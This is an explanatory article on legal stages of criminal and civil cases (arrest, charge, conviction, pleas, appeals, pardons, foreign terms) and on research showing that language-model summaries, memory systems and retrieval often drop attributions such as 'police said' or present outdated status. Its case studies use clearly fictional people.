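# Whether language models keep track of the legal status of claims about named people

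## The stages of a legal case and the ways a summary can misstate them

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to summarize news stories and court papers and to ask about other people by name. When the answer concerns a crime, the choice between "arrested", "charged" and "convicted" matters a great deal, because each word refers to a different stage of a case. Different officials make the decision at each stage, on different amounts of evidence, and years can pass between one stage and the next.

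The legal status of a claim about a person is where that claim stands in law on a given date. An answer can have the right name, town and crime and still get the status wrong, for example by using "convicted" where the record has "charged". Spotting such an error requires knowing what the statuses mean, and several don't mean what a newspaper reader would guess. American federal law is a convenient place to start because the government publishes plain-language definitions of its legal terms.

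### From accusation to verdict

The US Department of Justice's *Legal Terms Glossary* defines an allegation as "something that someone says happened". Anyone can make one. The US District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Legal Terms Glossary* describes it as one party's claim about the facts. In an investigation, police or prosecutors gather evidence. The person they investigate may never hear of it and may never be accused.

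An arrest puts a person in custody. To issue an arrest warrant, a judge needs probable cause, which is enough suspicion to believe that certain facts are probably true. This is a low standard, and the judge usually applies it without considering the suspect's side of the story.

A charge is a formal accusation that someone broke a particular law. The US Department of Justice glossary defines it as the law the police believe the defendant has broken, which is a little imprecise because a prosecutor usually decides what goes to court and may reject the charge on which the police made the arrest. An indictment is a charge issued by a grand jury, a group of citizens who hear the government's evidence in private and decide whether it justifies a trial. Neither the suspect nor a defense lawyer is entitled to attend. The US Department of Justice's *Steps in the Federal Criminal Process* explains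 that federal felony cases require an indictment unless the defendant waives it, but not every state requires one. A prosecutor can also file a charge without a grand jury, in a document called an information. "Charged" is therefore the safe general word in an American case, and "indicted" is correct only if a grand jury issued the charge.

At trial, a judge or jury hears the evidence from both sides. A conviction is a judgment of guilt, which at trial requires the prosecution to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. An acquittal is a judgment that the prosecution has not proved guilt to that standard. It resolves the charge without establishing that the defendant is innocent.

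A dismissal ends a charge without a verdict. The reason may be weak evidence, a procedural fault or a bargain over other charges, and in some cases the prosecutor can file again. A mistrial means the trial itself failed, and it does not decide whether the defendant is guilty. According to the glossary, the trial starts over with a new jury, though prosecutors sometimes drop the case instead. Lawyers call the formal outcome of a charge or case its disposition. Convictions, acquittals and dismissals are dispositions, but a mistrial on its own is not.

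### Pleas, and cases that end without a conviction

Most of these definitions assume a trial, but many defendants plead guilty instead, often under a plea deal in which the prosecutor offers a concession such as a lesser charge, a recommendation of a lighter sentence or the dismissal of other charges. A plea of not guilty moves the case toward trial and means only that the defendant is requiring the government to prove its case.

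A plea of no contest (*nolo contendere*) has the same effect as a guilty plea on the criminal sentence, but nobody may treat it as an admission for any other purpose. A victim who later sues still has to prove that the defendant did it. In federal court, a defendant needs the judge's consent to enter this plea, and the judge must first weigh the views of the parties and the public interest, according to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 623*.

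The Alford plea goes further, because the defendant accepts a conviction while maintaining innocence. It is named after *North Carolina v. Alford*, which the US Supreme Court decided on 23 November 1970 (full text on FindLaw). Alford was charged with first-degree murder, which could carry the death penalty. In December 1963 he pleaded guilty to second-degree murder, then testified that he had not committed the killing and was pleading guilty because of the threat of execution. The trial judge heard a summary of the prosecution's evidence, accepted the plea and imposed the maximum sentence of 30 years. The Supreme Court found no constitutional error in accepting the plea. It reasoned that a guilty plea normally includes both an admission of guilt and consent to judgment without trial, but that a defendant may consent without the admission if the choice is intelligent and the record contains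 strong evidence of guilt.

Rubin's *Acceptance of Alford Guilty Pleas* explains that states may forbid Alford pleas, let judges decide whether to accept them, or require judges to accept them. Rubin also reports a 2019 disagreement among North Carolina appeals judges over whether an Alford plea is a separate kind of plea or a guilty plea without the admission. After an Alford plea to second-degree murder, a summary can correctly say that the defendant "was convicted of second-degree murder", but not that the defendant "admitted the murder".

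Under deferred adjudication, a person can plead guilty in open court, spend years under supervision, and never be convicted. Texas law lets a judge take a plea of guilty or no contest, hear evidence, and find that it substantiates guilt without entering a finding of guilt. The judge instead places the defendant under supervision, for up to ten years in a felony case, with some possibility of extension. If the defendant breaks the conditions, the court can return to the original charge and convict. If the period ends without that happening, the judge must dismiss the case. With a listed exception, the dismissal does not count as a conviction under Texas laws that restrict what convicted people can do. A summarizer that infers "convicted" from "pleaded guilty" will usually be right, but it will be wrong when the court never entered a finding of guilt.

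### What can happen after a conviction

In an appeal, a higher court reviews whether the trial court handled the case properly. The conviction ordinarily stands while the appeal is pending. If the higher court finds a serious error, it may reverse the decision, or set it aside, and it will often remand the case, or send it back for the lower court to deal with again. An American defendant whose conviction is reversed may therefore still face the same charge.

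English law has a different default. Under section 2 of the Criminal Appeal Act 1968, the Court of Appeal must quash a conviction it thinks unsafe, and the trial court then records an acquittal unless the appeal judges order a retrial. A person whose conviction was "overturned on appeal" may therefore have been acquitted if the case was in London, but may be awaiting trial if it was in Louisiana.

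A presidential pardon "does not signify innocence", according to the US Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 22 August 2025, though people often read it that way. It is an act of forgiveness that lifts some of the legal consequences of a conviction, such as limits on voting or jury service, and both the conviction and the pardon then appear on the person's record. The Delaware Board of Pardons' *Frequently Asked Questions* likewise says that the state's pardons restore civil rights without removing the historical fact of the conviction. A pardon also doesn't prove that there was a conviction, since presidents have occasionally pardoned people who had not been charged. A commutation only reduces a sentence.

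Expungement changes the criminal record itself, but old newspaper reports of the case remain. In the federal system, only a court can grant it, and courts rarely do. States have their own procedures. LawInfo's *Is There a Difference Between an Expungement and a Pardon?* notes that a person with an expunged charge can generally tell an employer that they have no criminal history, but applicants for some jobs, such as police officer or teacher, may still have to disclose the charge.

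### Civil liability

In a civil case, one party, the plaintiff, sues another, usually for money. Civil and criminal cases both have a "defendant", which is one reason they are easy to confuse. A civil court can find the defendant liable and order payment of damages, but it cannot convict. In the United States, it generally needs only to find the plaintiff's version more likely than not, so a jury that finds a man liable for an assault has found that he probably did it. A summary that says he was "convicted of assault" wrongly implies that a criminal court found him guilty under a higher standard of proof.

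In a civil case, a court can enter a default judgment against a defendant who fails to answer or appear, without testing the evidence as it would at trial. A settlement ends the dispute by agreement, often with a payment, and contains no finding unless the parties agree to one. A summary that changes "settled the lawsuit" to "was found responsible" reports a decision that no court made.

### Terms that do not translate

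English-language reports tend to translate the French status *mise en examen* as "charged" or "indicted". An investigating judge, who gathers evidence before any trial, can impose it when serious or consistent indications make a person's guilt plausible. The judge decides only at the end of the investigation whether to send the person to trial. A weaker status, *témoin assisté* (assisted witness), applies when there is some evidence against a person but too little for *mise en examen*, and the judge cannot send an assisted witness to trial. If the case goes no further, the judge closes it with a *non-lieu*, which may mean that the investigation did not establish the facts or that the time limit for prosecution had run out.

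*Mise en examen* often ends without a conviction. Provisional figures in the French Ministère de la Justice's *Références statistiques Justice* (2026) cover 30,762 suspects whose judicial investigations ended in 2025. Of these, 8,217 (26.7%) were discharged without trial (*non-lieu*), after investigations that had lasted 40 months on average. An American indictment means that a grand jury has found enough evidence to justify a trial, so calling these people "indicted" would wrongly imply that the evidence against them had been found sufficient for one.

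Service-Public (2026), the French government's information site for citizens, has an English page on *mise en examen* that looks like an unrevised automatic translation. The key term is missing in several places, and the page variously calls a person with this status "suspect", "accused", "indicted" and "defendant". A language model that draws on such a page gets no consistent English term for the status. The page does correctly state that the investigating judge does not rule on guilt.

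Until 2015, Spanish law called a suspect *imputado* even when there was only suspicion and no formal charge. Legislators replaced the term because the public heard it as a mark of guilt, as Gómez-Acebo & Pombo's *Principales novedades en la Ley de Enjuiciamiento Criminal tras la reforma* (2018) recounts. The person is now called *investigado* during the investigation and *encausado* once a judge finds enough evidence to continue. Spanish news archives from before the change still use *imputado*, and translating it as "charged" will overstate how far many old cases had gone.

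Scottish juries long had a third verdict, "not proven", which was legally an acquittal, although many people took it for something less. The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025) says the verdict was widely misunderstood, had no statutory definition and could stigmatise the accused. It was abolished for new trials from 1 January 2026. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains that only two verdicts are available unless, before that date, the court had read the indictment to the jury or, in a trial without a jury, the first witness had taken the oath. Older "not proven" verdicts remain part of people's histories, and an accurate summary would say that the person was "acquitted, by a verdict of not proven".

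### Six fields

The claim "he was convicted" is incomplete. Readers can check a claim about legal status only if it gives the person, the act or charge, the stage, the court, the date and the source.

The person field has to identify one human being, which a name alone may not do. The charge matters because a status belongs to a charge and only loosely to a person, so someone facing three charges has three statuses, which can differ. The stage field holds one of the terms defined above and, once a charge has ended, its disposition. The court determines which rules and vocabulary apply. It also limits what an outcome settles, since the same conduct can lead to charges under both state and federal law, and a president cannot pardon a state offense. The date is needed because every other field can go out of date. The source shows whether the claim rests on a judgment, a police statement or a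 neighbor's account, and it appears in a sentence as attribution, the words that identify who makes the claim.

### One invented case

Dorrit Valmeyer is a fictional person who keeps the accounts of a rowing club in Kestrel County, a fictional American county. In early 2025 the club's treasurer tells the sheriff that money is missing. The table shows what happens next in the case, with a one-sentence summary that would have been correct on each date.

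| Date | What happens | A correct summary on that date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Deputies arrest her | Deputies arrested Dorrit Valmeyer, a 46-year-old bookkeeper, on 3 March 2025 on suspicion of stealing from a rowing club, the Kestrel County sheriff said; prosecutors have not charged her. |
| 21 March 2025 | A grand jury indicts her on three charges | A Kestrel County grand jury indicted Valmeyer on 21 March 2025 for theft, forgery and computer fraud, according to the indictment; she has not yet entered a plea. |
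| 9 September 2025 | She pleads guilty to forgery under a plea deal; the court convicts her of it and dismisses the other two charges | Kestrel County Superior Court convicted Valmeyer of forgery on 9 September 2025 after she pleaded guilty, and dismissed charges of theft and computer fraud, court records show. |
| 6 October 2025 | She appeals | Valmeyer filed an appeal on 6 October 2025 against her forgery conviction in Kestrel County Superior Court, according to the notice of appeal; the conviction stands in the meantime. |
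| 18 May 2026 | The appeals court reverses and remands, because the judge never checked that she understood her plea | The state court of appeals reversed Valmeyer's forgery conviction on 18 May 2026, according to its opinion, and sent the charge back to Kestrel County Superior Court, where it is pending. |

A good summary leaves the court field empty on the first date, because no court has the case yet. On the last date, Valmeyer is neither convicted nor acquitted of forgery. If an English court had quashed the conviction without ordering a retrial, the correct word would have been "acquitted". The summary should not say that she was cleared of theft or computer fraud, because no judge or jury ruled on either charge. Whether the prosecutor can revive those charges now that the plea no longer stands depends on the agreement and on state law.

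### The errors, defined on the example

An overstatement gives a person a worse status than the record supports. An example is "Valmeyer stole from the rowing club", written on the day of the arrest. Another is "convicted of theft" in September, which is easier to miss because Valmeyer was convicted of forgery that day.

An understatement gives a claim a weaker legal status than the record supports. In October 2025, a cautious writer might write that Valmeyer "allegedly" forged documents, perhaps because an appeal was pending. But she had already admitted the forgery in court and the judge had convicted her, and the appeal changed neither fact.

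A status is outdated if it was correct when the source was written but has since changed. "Convicted of forgery" is accurate in a news story from September 2025 but false in an answer from June 2026. An old source can also understate the status of one charge while overstating that of another, as the March story about three charges does by October 2025, when it understates the forgery charge and overstates the other two.

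In a wrong-person error, the charge, stage, court and date may all be accurate, but the answer attaches them to somebody else, such as a dentist named D. Valmeyer two states away. An invented status has no source, as when an answer reports a three-year prison sentence that appears nowhere in the defendant's case. This is a form of hallucination, which is model output that states as fact something no source supports.

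These categories overlap. Overstatement and understatement describe the direction of an error, while the other three describe how it came about. For example, "convicted" in June 2026 is both outdated and an overstatement. Anyone who scores a model's answers has to decide whether to count such an error once or twice.

### A branching path

Calling one legal status "worse" or "weaker" than another suggests a sequence in which each stage is a little closer to guilt: accused, arrested, charged, convicted. *Criminal Justice Process*, a US Department of Justice guide to environmental prosecutions, gives a similar sequence of ten numbered steps from investigation to appeal, but notes that simple cases may skip some.

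Acquittal does not fit on that ladder, because an acquitted person is further along than someone awaiting trial but in a far better position. Describing that person as "charged with theft" is historically true but misleading about where the case stands. In most legal systems, an acquittal is a firm end to the case. After a not-guilty verdict in an American federal case, the government may not appeal or charge the person with the same crime again in federal court, according to an outline from Fox News. England and Wales allow an exception for a list of qualifying offenses. Prosecutors there can ask the Court of Appeal to quash an acquittal, but only with the personal consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, according to the Crown Prosecution Service.

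Real cases don't all follow the same sequence of stages. In *From Docket Minutes to Case Trajectories*, Hosseini Sereshgi, Rosen and colleagues (2026) assembled 130,640 criminal cases from New Orleans court records dated 1992 to August 2026, and had to model each case as a graph of states with several exits. Prosecutors sometimes refused some charges in a case and pursued others. Guilty pleas came at various stages. Some records went from a first appearance to a plea of not guilty, with no entry showing that the charges had been accepted. The researchers could treat "charges refused" as the end of a case only after checking that nothing followed it. The clerks' notes were also hard for an outsider to read, since a finding of probable cause might be written in full, as "CFPRC" or as "P.C."

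In a companion study, *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) labeled 19,459 proceedings in 2,533 court cases from a mid-sized American city. They used twenty possible outcomes, five of which they count as ending a case. The median case had seven proceedings and the longest had 61, and a single hearing often produced more than one outcome. They deliberately included extra cases with rare outcomes, so their sample cannot show how often each ending occurs. Even so, a news story written after one hearing out of seven describes the case at a single point, and its course may still change several times.

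### Where a model's answer comes from

A chatbot can answer a question about Valmeyer in three ways, and each invites different errors.

A language model can answer from training alone. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to fit a body of text, and what the model retains about a person comes from all of that text, without a reliable label for the source or date of each piece. The text also stops at a cutoff date. A model whose training text ended in December 2025 would describe Valmeyer as convicted, if it had retained anything about her. It might retain almost nothing about an obscure bookkeeper and still produce a plausible outcome.

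A language model can also work from a document that the user supplies, such as an article or a judgment pasted into the conversation. The user can then check the answer against the document. The most common risk is that the model changes the wording and drops an attribution such as "the sheriff said". The answer is also only as current as the document. With a long court record, the model may also get the order of events wrong. Hosseini Sereshgi and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models often misordered events that were far apart in time. They built their own chronologies directly from dated docket entries for that reason, though they did not test the problem themselves.

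Or the system can use retrieval, which means fetching documents, often by searching the web, and writing its answer from them. Retrieval can find the May 2026 appeal decision that is missing from the training data. It can also return the story about the indictment, which more newspapers carried, or a page about the dentist. Many chatbots mix all three sources in one reply, and a reader cannot tell which one supplied the word "convicted" unless the reply gives a source and a date.

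## How summarizing removes "alleged" and "police said"

A person's legal status in a news report often depends on a few words that are easy to skip. "Valmeyer allegedly stole from the rowing club" means only that somebody has accused her. Adverbs are among the first words people and machines cut when they shorten a text, and cutting "allegedly" turns the accusation into a statement that a crime took place and that she committed it.

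### The words that carry status

English marks an accusation in several ways. An attribution is a reporting verb and its subject, as in "police said" or "prosecutors allege". A hedge, such as "allegedly" or "reportedly", marks a claim as uncertain or unproven without identifying who made it. Phrases such as "on suspicion of", "accused of" and "charged with" give the stage of the case and also present the act as an accusation rather than a fact. "Arrested on suspicion of theft" leaves open whether there was a theft at all, but readers can easily take "arrested for theft" to mean that the theft happened and the police caught the thief.

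Readers notice these words when they judge a case. Kreiss, Wang and Potts (2020), in *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives*, collected 1,821 short crime stories from local American news sites. For almost every story, at least five people rated how likely it was that the main suspect was guilty, then highlighted the passages behind their rating. The words they highlighted most, and more often than chance would predict, included "accused", "charged", "said" and forms of "allege".

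Almost all of these words can be removed without making a sentence ungrammatical. A sentence that loses "allegedly" still reads well and describes the same event, so the change is harder to notice than a missing "not", which reverses the meaning and often makes the sentence absurd. A summary is supposed to keep the main points, which in a crime story seem to be who did what to whom, and the source of each claim looks like padding. A careful reporter may also attribute nearly every sentence to the police, and cutting repeated phrases is normally good editing. But each "police said" covers only the claim next to it, so a summary that keeps one attribution out of six can present the other five claims as fact.

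### One sentence, rewritten three times

Suppose a local paper reports the arrest of Dorrit Valmeyer, the invented bookkeeper, in one sentence. A model shortens that sentence, then shortens its own version twice more.

| Version | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Original (34 words) | Deputies arrested Dorrit Valmeyer, a 46-year-old bookkeeper, on Monday on suspicion of stealing from a rowing club, the Kestrel County sheriff said, after the club's treasurer alleged that she had written checks to herself. | |
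| First rewrite (20 words) | Deputies arrested bookkeeper Dorrit Valmeyer on suspicion of stealing from a rowing club after she allegedly wrote checks to herself. | The sheriff and the treasurer, along with her age and the day |
| Second rewrite (16 words) | Deputies arrested bookkeeper Dorrit Valmeyer for stealing from a rowing club by writing checks to herself. | "On suspicion of" and "allegedly" |
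| Third rewrite (13 words) | Bookkeeper Dorrit Valmeyer stole from a rowing club by writing checks to herself. | The arrest |

The first rewrite is still accurate about Valmeyer's status but omits who accused her. In the original, her accuser is the treasurer, who also handles the club's money and might have reasons to blame somebody else. Without that detail, readers will probably assume that the police made the allegation. In the second rewrite, "for stealing" makes the theft sound proven. The third omits the arrest, the only event in the original that the sheriff could confirm.

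The final sentence contains no invented name, place or act, so a fact-checker who compared only those details with the original would find nothing wrong. It is still a serious overstatement and an example of claim laundering, which means restating a contested claim as fact when the source attributed it to someone.

A correct summary could have been just as short. "Deputies arrested bookkeeper Dorrit Valmeyer on suspicion of stealing from a rowing club" also has thirteen words, and it omits the detail about the checks instead.

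### How often models launder claims

In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) looked for claim laundering in rewrites of real news. Their dataset, ReTold-2k, starts from 2,000 English-language articles published between 2014 and 2026. Three small commercial models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) each summarized every article to about 55% of its length. One of the three also retold each article as a short story from the point of view of an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a neighbor or a journalist.

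The two models that had not written a given text then compared it with the source. The researchers excluded the model that wrote it because models tend to judge their own output leniently. The judging models checked for six distortions: omitting who committed a harmful act, swapping perpetrator and victim, reducing a stated cause to a sequence of events, presenting an attributed claim as fact, dropping important content, and adding new content. For each distortion in a story, they also decided whether the narrator's point of view justified it.

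On average, the judging models flagged claim laundering in 44.9% of summaries, more than any other distortion, and in 34.0% of stories. But the models applied the same definition very differently. For summaries, the standard deviation across the three models was 24.5 percentage points, so their highest and lowest rates must be at least 42 points apart. The strictest model might, for instance, have flagged 69% of summaries and the most lenient 20%. This spread measures disagreement between the models, not sampling error.

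The definition is also broad, because the instructions covered any claim that the source attributes to a speaker. About a quarter of the articles were on neutral subjects such as trade, diplomacy and sports. Changing "the company said sales rose" to "sales rose" counts as much as changing "police said he fired the gun" to "he fired the gun". So the study does not show that models turn accusations into facts in nearly half of crime summaries. The rate for criminal accusations could be lower if models handle them more carefully, or higher because crime reports contain many attributions that a summary could drop.

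The results also don't show that summaries present more allegations as fact than stories do. A summary has no narrator, so every change counted against it, while for stories the researchers set aside changes that the narrator's viewpoint justified. They also counted attribution cues with parsing software, without a judging model, and found 0.65 per hundred words in the summaries and 0.28 in the stories. The stories also tended to lighten the perpetrator's responsibility, which is an error in the other direction. The summaries averaged 304 words, and a two-sentence chatbot answer has much less room for attribution.

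Tools that answer questions from a set of documents make the same error. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on sets of 10 to 300 documents about the legal fight over a US ban on TikTok. Half of the full set was news articles and nearly half was legal documents. The five questions ranged from a broad request for the main arguments to detailed ones about particular court cases. One researcher checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them (30%). The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which gives citations for its answers.

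Few of these errors were invented names or numbers. More often, the tools described a document's purpose or audience without support in the text, or turned somebody's opinion into a general statement, which the researchers call "attribution drift". One senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Some answers kept a hedge such as "is seen as" but left out who saw it that way. A journalist who checks only names, dates and figures will therefore miss many of these errors.

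The study does not give a separate rate for attribution drift. Forty answers on one topic, checked by one person, can show that an error occurs but not how often, and the researchers call their findings directional. They tested the tools in July and August 2025, with models that have since been replaced.

### Whether models can tell a claim from a fact

Models may drop "alleged" and "police said" because they cannot distinguish "X happened" from "somebody says X happened". In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested how well models separate fact, belief and knowledge. The version published in 2025 covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X" and then asks whether they believe X. The right answer is always yes, even when X is false. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish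 belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead.

But the study's best-known result is less relevant to crime reports than its result for third-person beliefs, because "police said" reports what someone other than the user claims. The closest equivalent in the test is "Mary believes that X", where the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older ones.

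Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, found that the first-person failure arose because models often checked whether a claim was true when the question was whether the user believed it. They tried 18 wordings on ten models with downloadable weights. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims. Telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four ways of stating a belief, such as "I think" and "I suppose".

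So current models can probably separate an accusation from a fact when a question requires it. But people who request a summary don't usually ask the model to include who claimed what.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested rewriting directly, though on scientific and medical text. Five models paraphrased single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, and also rewrote the research findings as if for a newspaper and the radiology sentences for patients. Another model then judged whether each rewrite or its source expressed more certainty. The researchers compared this model's judgments with those of 129 people. The people agreed with one another only weakly, but the model matched their average view better than a typical individual did.

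Depending on the model, the level of certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrased research findings and in 44% to 75% of the newspaper versions. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but two raised and lowered it about equally often on the science text, and one lowered it more often on the medical text. In the newspaper versions, some models switched to phrases such as "Scientists have" and stronger verbs such as "discovered". The same judging model found a change in certainty in only 23.9% of news versions written by human journalists, but this comparison is rough because the journalists were not working to the same instructions.

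These results suggest that looking like padding is not the only reason attributions disappear. A paraphrase doesn't need to be shorter than its source, and differences in length did not fully explain the shift toward certainty. The researchers also found no meaningful correlation between whether a model already believed a claim and whether it strengthened that claim. They suggest that models may have absorbed the confident style of science journalism, or that training may reward decisive answers, but have not established either explanation.

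Instructions helped less here than in Nguyen and Salim's test. When the prompt asked the models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the original certainty, the share of newspaper versions with a changed level of certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The third instruction mostly removed the overall tilt toward certainty by bringing increases and decreases roughly into balance. Individual rewrites could still make a claim about a person more or less certain than it was in the source.

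Larger models did not always do better. On newspaper rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its smallest version.

Summarizing may remove some hedges more often than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summarizing Japanese medical videos mainly removed conversational hedges and left formal ones in place or made them slightly more frequent. If the same is true of English crime news, "allegedly" is more likely to survive than a neighbor's "I think it was her". That would help only modestly, because the casual phrase is the one that shows how weak the evidence is.

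### What repeated rewriting adds

News passes through several rewrites before it reaches a reader. A police statement becomes an agency report, then a local story, then a search summary, which a chatbot may summarize. Each rewrite has a small chance of dropping "on suspicion of", but these add up to a large chance over the whole chain, and a later rewrite cannot restore the phrase without going back to the original.

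Belem and colleagues ran such chains by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. In the radiology text, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain than the original after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share of sentences that became less certain hardly changed. In the science text, most of the distortion occurred in the first paraphrase, and later ones added little. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per hundred words, so the models had more to remove, although the researchers do not claim that this caused the difference. Crime reports also contain many such markers, so paraphrasing may affect them more like the radiology text, but nobody appears to have tested this. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes a similar build-up of small changes in chains of translation, with longer chains generally distorting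 the text more.

Rewriting also happens out of the user's sight in AI assistants with long-term memory, where a model condenses past conversations into short notes that later answers rely on. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examined how such systems store hearsay, using a fictional employee, Alice, who had permission only to view files. When a user mentioned in passing that Alice had been promoted to administrator, two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, stored a flat statement that she had administrator access. Both did so for all five phrasings of the remark that Kwon tried. A simple system that stored the conversation word for word kept the tentative wording.

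A third product, Zep, was more selective about which qualifiers it removed. In tests with twelve invented people, it never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact. But it removed the attribution in all twelve cases where the remark had one, and it turned rumor into fact in eleven of twelve. This pattern is bad for preserving legal status, because criminal allegations usually come with an attribution ("police said") and seldom with a "probably".

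Kwon then tested whether wording changed the decisions of an AI agent, a program that uses a model to make decisions. The agent had to decide whether to grant Alice's requests for access. On four of five models, "Alice is reportedly an admin" led to as many wrong approvals as "Alice is an admin". Attributing the claim to a user also made little difference on most models. "Probably" was much more effective at preventing wrong approvals. So even when a memory system keeps "reportedly", the model that reads the note may treat the claim as settled. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, almost always avoided this mistake.

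The same error could occur with a claim about a named person. A user might mention a cousin's claim that the rowing club's bookkeeper has been stealing. The assistant could store this as "The rowing club's bookkeeper stole money" and use that note months later when the user asks whom to hire. Kwon did not test a case like this. The experiments used constructed decisions about access and budgets, so they show how the error can arise but not how often it does in ordinary use.

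Keeping the tentative wording was the most effective remedy at the time notes were stored. When Kwon instructed the model writing the notes to preserve the user's hedges and attributions, the rate of wrong approvals fell from 45% to 10%, and notes based on confident statements from a reliable source remained usable. Adding an "unverified" label beside a flat statement worked much less reliably. Giving the agent a second, reliable record to check eliminated the wrong approvals in the three models tested.

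If forty news sites repeat one police statement and each drops "police said", the result looks like forty sources confirming a crime. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models detect when several pages depend on one source. Each of its 100 scenarios, all about invented subjects, had five pages repeating a claim from a single weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. Seven of the twelve models tested presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of the scenarios. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 5% or fewer.

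The main test may make those five look safer than they are, because its original page gave signs of being unreliable and copies of a police statement usually give none. When the researchers made every page equally neutral and changed only which pages cited which, just three models (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8) clearly distinguished one shared source from two independent ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost never been fooled in the main test, called the claim established in 68 and 53 of 100 single-source cases, respectively.

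One experiment in *LaunderBench* shows the information being lost in a model's written briefing. GPT-4o first assessed the sources and correctly marked 97 of the 100 scenarios as weak or circular. When it then answered from its own briefing, without the original pages, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching its earlier assessment as a separate label reduced this to 3. GPT-4o is an old model and the claims were not about crimes, but the result suggests that a system could preserve legal status by recording "arrested, not charged, according to the sheriff, 3 March 2025" in a separate field and passing it along with the text. The status would then be kept even if a rewrite dropped "allegedly." The label has to be right, though, because models given labels that wrongly described the sources as independent repeated the mistake almost every time.

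### Evidence from crime reports alone

No published study seems to have measured how often language models drop "alleged" or "police said" from crime reports. The closest experiment tested people. Kreiss, Franke and Degen (2019), in *Uncertain evidence statements and guilt perception in iterative reproductions of crime stories*, had 74 students read short crime stories and retell them from memory. Other students then retold those versions, in chains of five. Each story came in two forms, with a last sentence suggesting either strong or weak evidence against the suspects.

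Average length fell from 159 words to 25, and hedges made up a smaller share of each successive version. In one original, police arrested two suspects who were "allegedly" responsible for damaging beehives. By the fifth retelling, the suspects "were arrested for destroying a beehive", the same shift as in Valmeyer's second rewrite.

Ratings from 4,573 people did not show that readers of the later versions were more convinced of the suspects' guilt. Ratings of the evidence's strength and of the chance of a conviction fell over the chain when the original evidence was strong, and stayed about level when it was weak. Hedges mainly changed what readers thought the writer believed, and had little effect on the readers' own view of the suspect. These results are a reason not to assume that every lost "allegedly" persuades somebody of a person's guilt.

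In the weak-evidence stories, versions that were shorter or less like the original than others at the same point in the chain got higher guilt ratings. Few people in the 2020 study of local crime news rated a suspect as very unlikely to be guilty, even though the stories were full of "allegedly" and "police say", so readers may also lean toward guilt from the start. A summary that reports an arrest as a theft is wrong even if it doesn't change anyone's mind. An employer who reads "Valmeyer stole from a rowing club" may reject her without weighing the evidence.

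### Whether the reader can check the source

A defender of AI summaries can reply that if a summary drops "on suspicion of", a careful reader can click through to the article and find it.

Few people click the source links in AI search summaries. Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb of the Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, which included nearly 69,000 Google searches according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. More than half of the participants made at least one search that produced an AI summary. Participants clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to such pages, according to figures quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there was none. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans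 say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults read these summaries at least sometimes.

Those figures cover all searches, most of which have little at stake. Someone looking up a future tenant or business partner may well be more careful. But even if they clicked on cited sources ten times as often, nine visits in ten would end without such a click. A reader also needs a reason to be suspicious, and nothing in "Valmeyer stole from a rowing club" suggests that anything is missing.

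Checking works best when the reader already has the document, as a lawyer does after pasting a judgment into a chatbot, or when the tool links each statement to a passage. NotebookLM's lower error rate in Hagar and colleagues' test is consistent with this, although the three tools also differed in other ways. Checking works poorly when the cited page is itself a careless rewrite, and not at all when the claim comes from a memory note that no longer records its source. A reader who opens the local paper's story about Valmeyer will see that the reporter wrote "on suspicion of", but will learn only how her case stood in March 2025.

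## When the case has changed since the source was written

A summary can keep every "alleged" and "police said" and still give the wrong legal status, because the case may have changed since the reporter wrote the story. A reader can find the error only by checking a later source.

Take Anselm Quorrie, a fictional school caretaker.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 June 2025 | Prosecutors charge Quorrie with arson after a fire in a school storeroom, and nine news sites report the charge |
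| 31 October 2025 | The training text of a chatbot's model ends |
| 12 February 2026 | A jury acquits Quorrie, and one local paper reports the verdict |
| 6 July 2026 | A landlord asks the chatbot about Quorrie |

### Training that stops before the verdict

If the chatbot answers from training alone, it can tell the landlord at most that Quorrie faces an arson charge. That was correct on the last day covered by the training text, but it has been false for almost five months by the time the landlord reads it.

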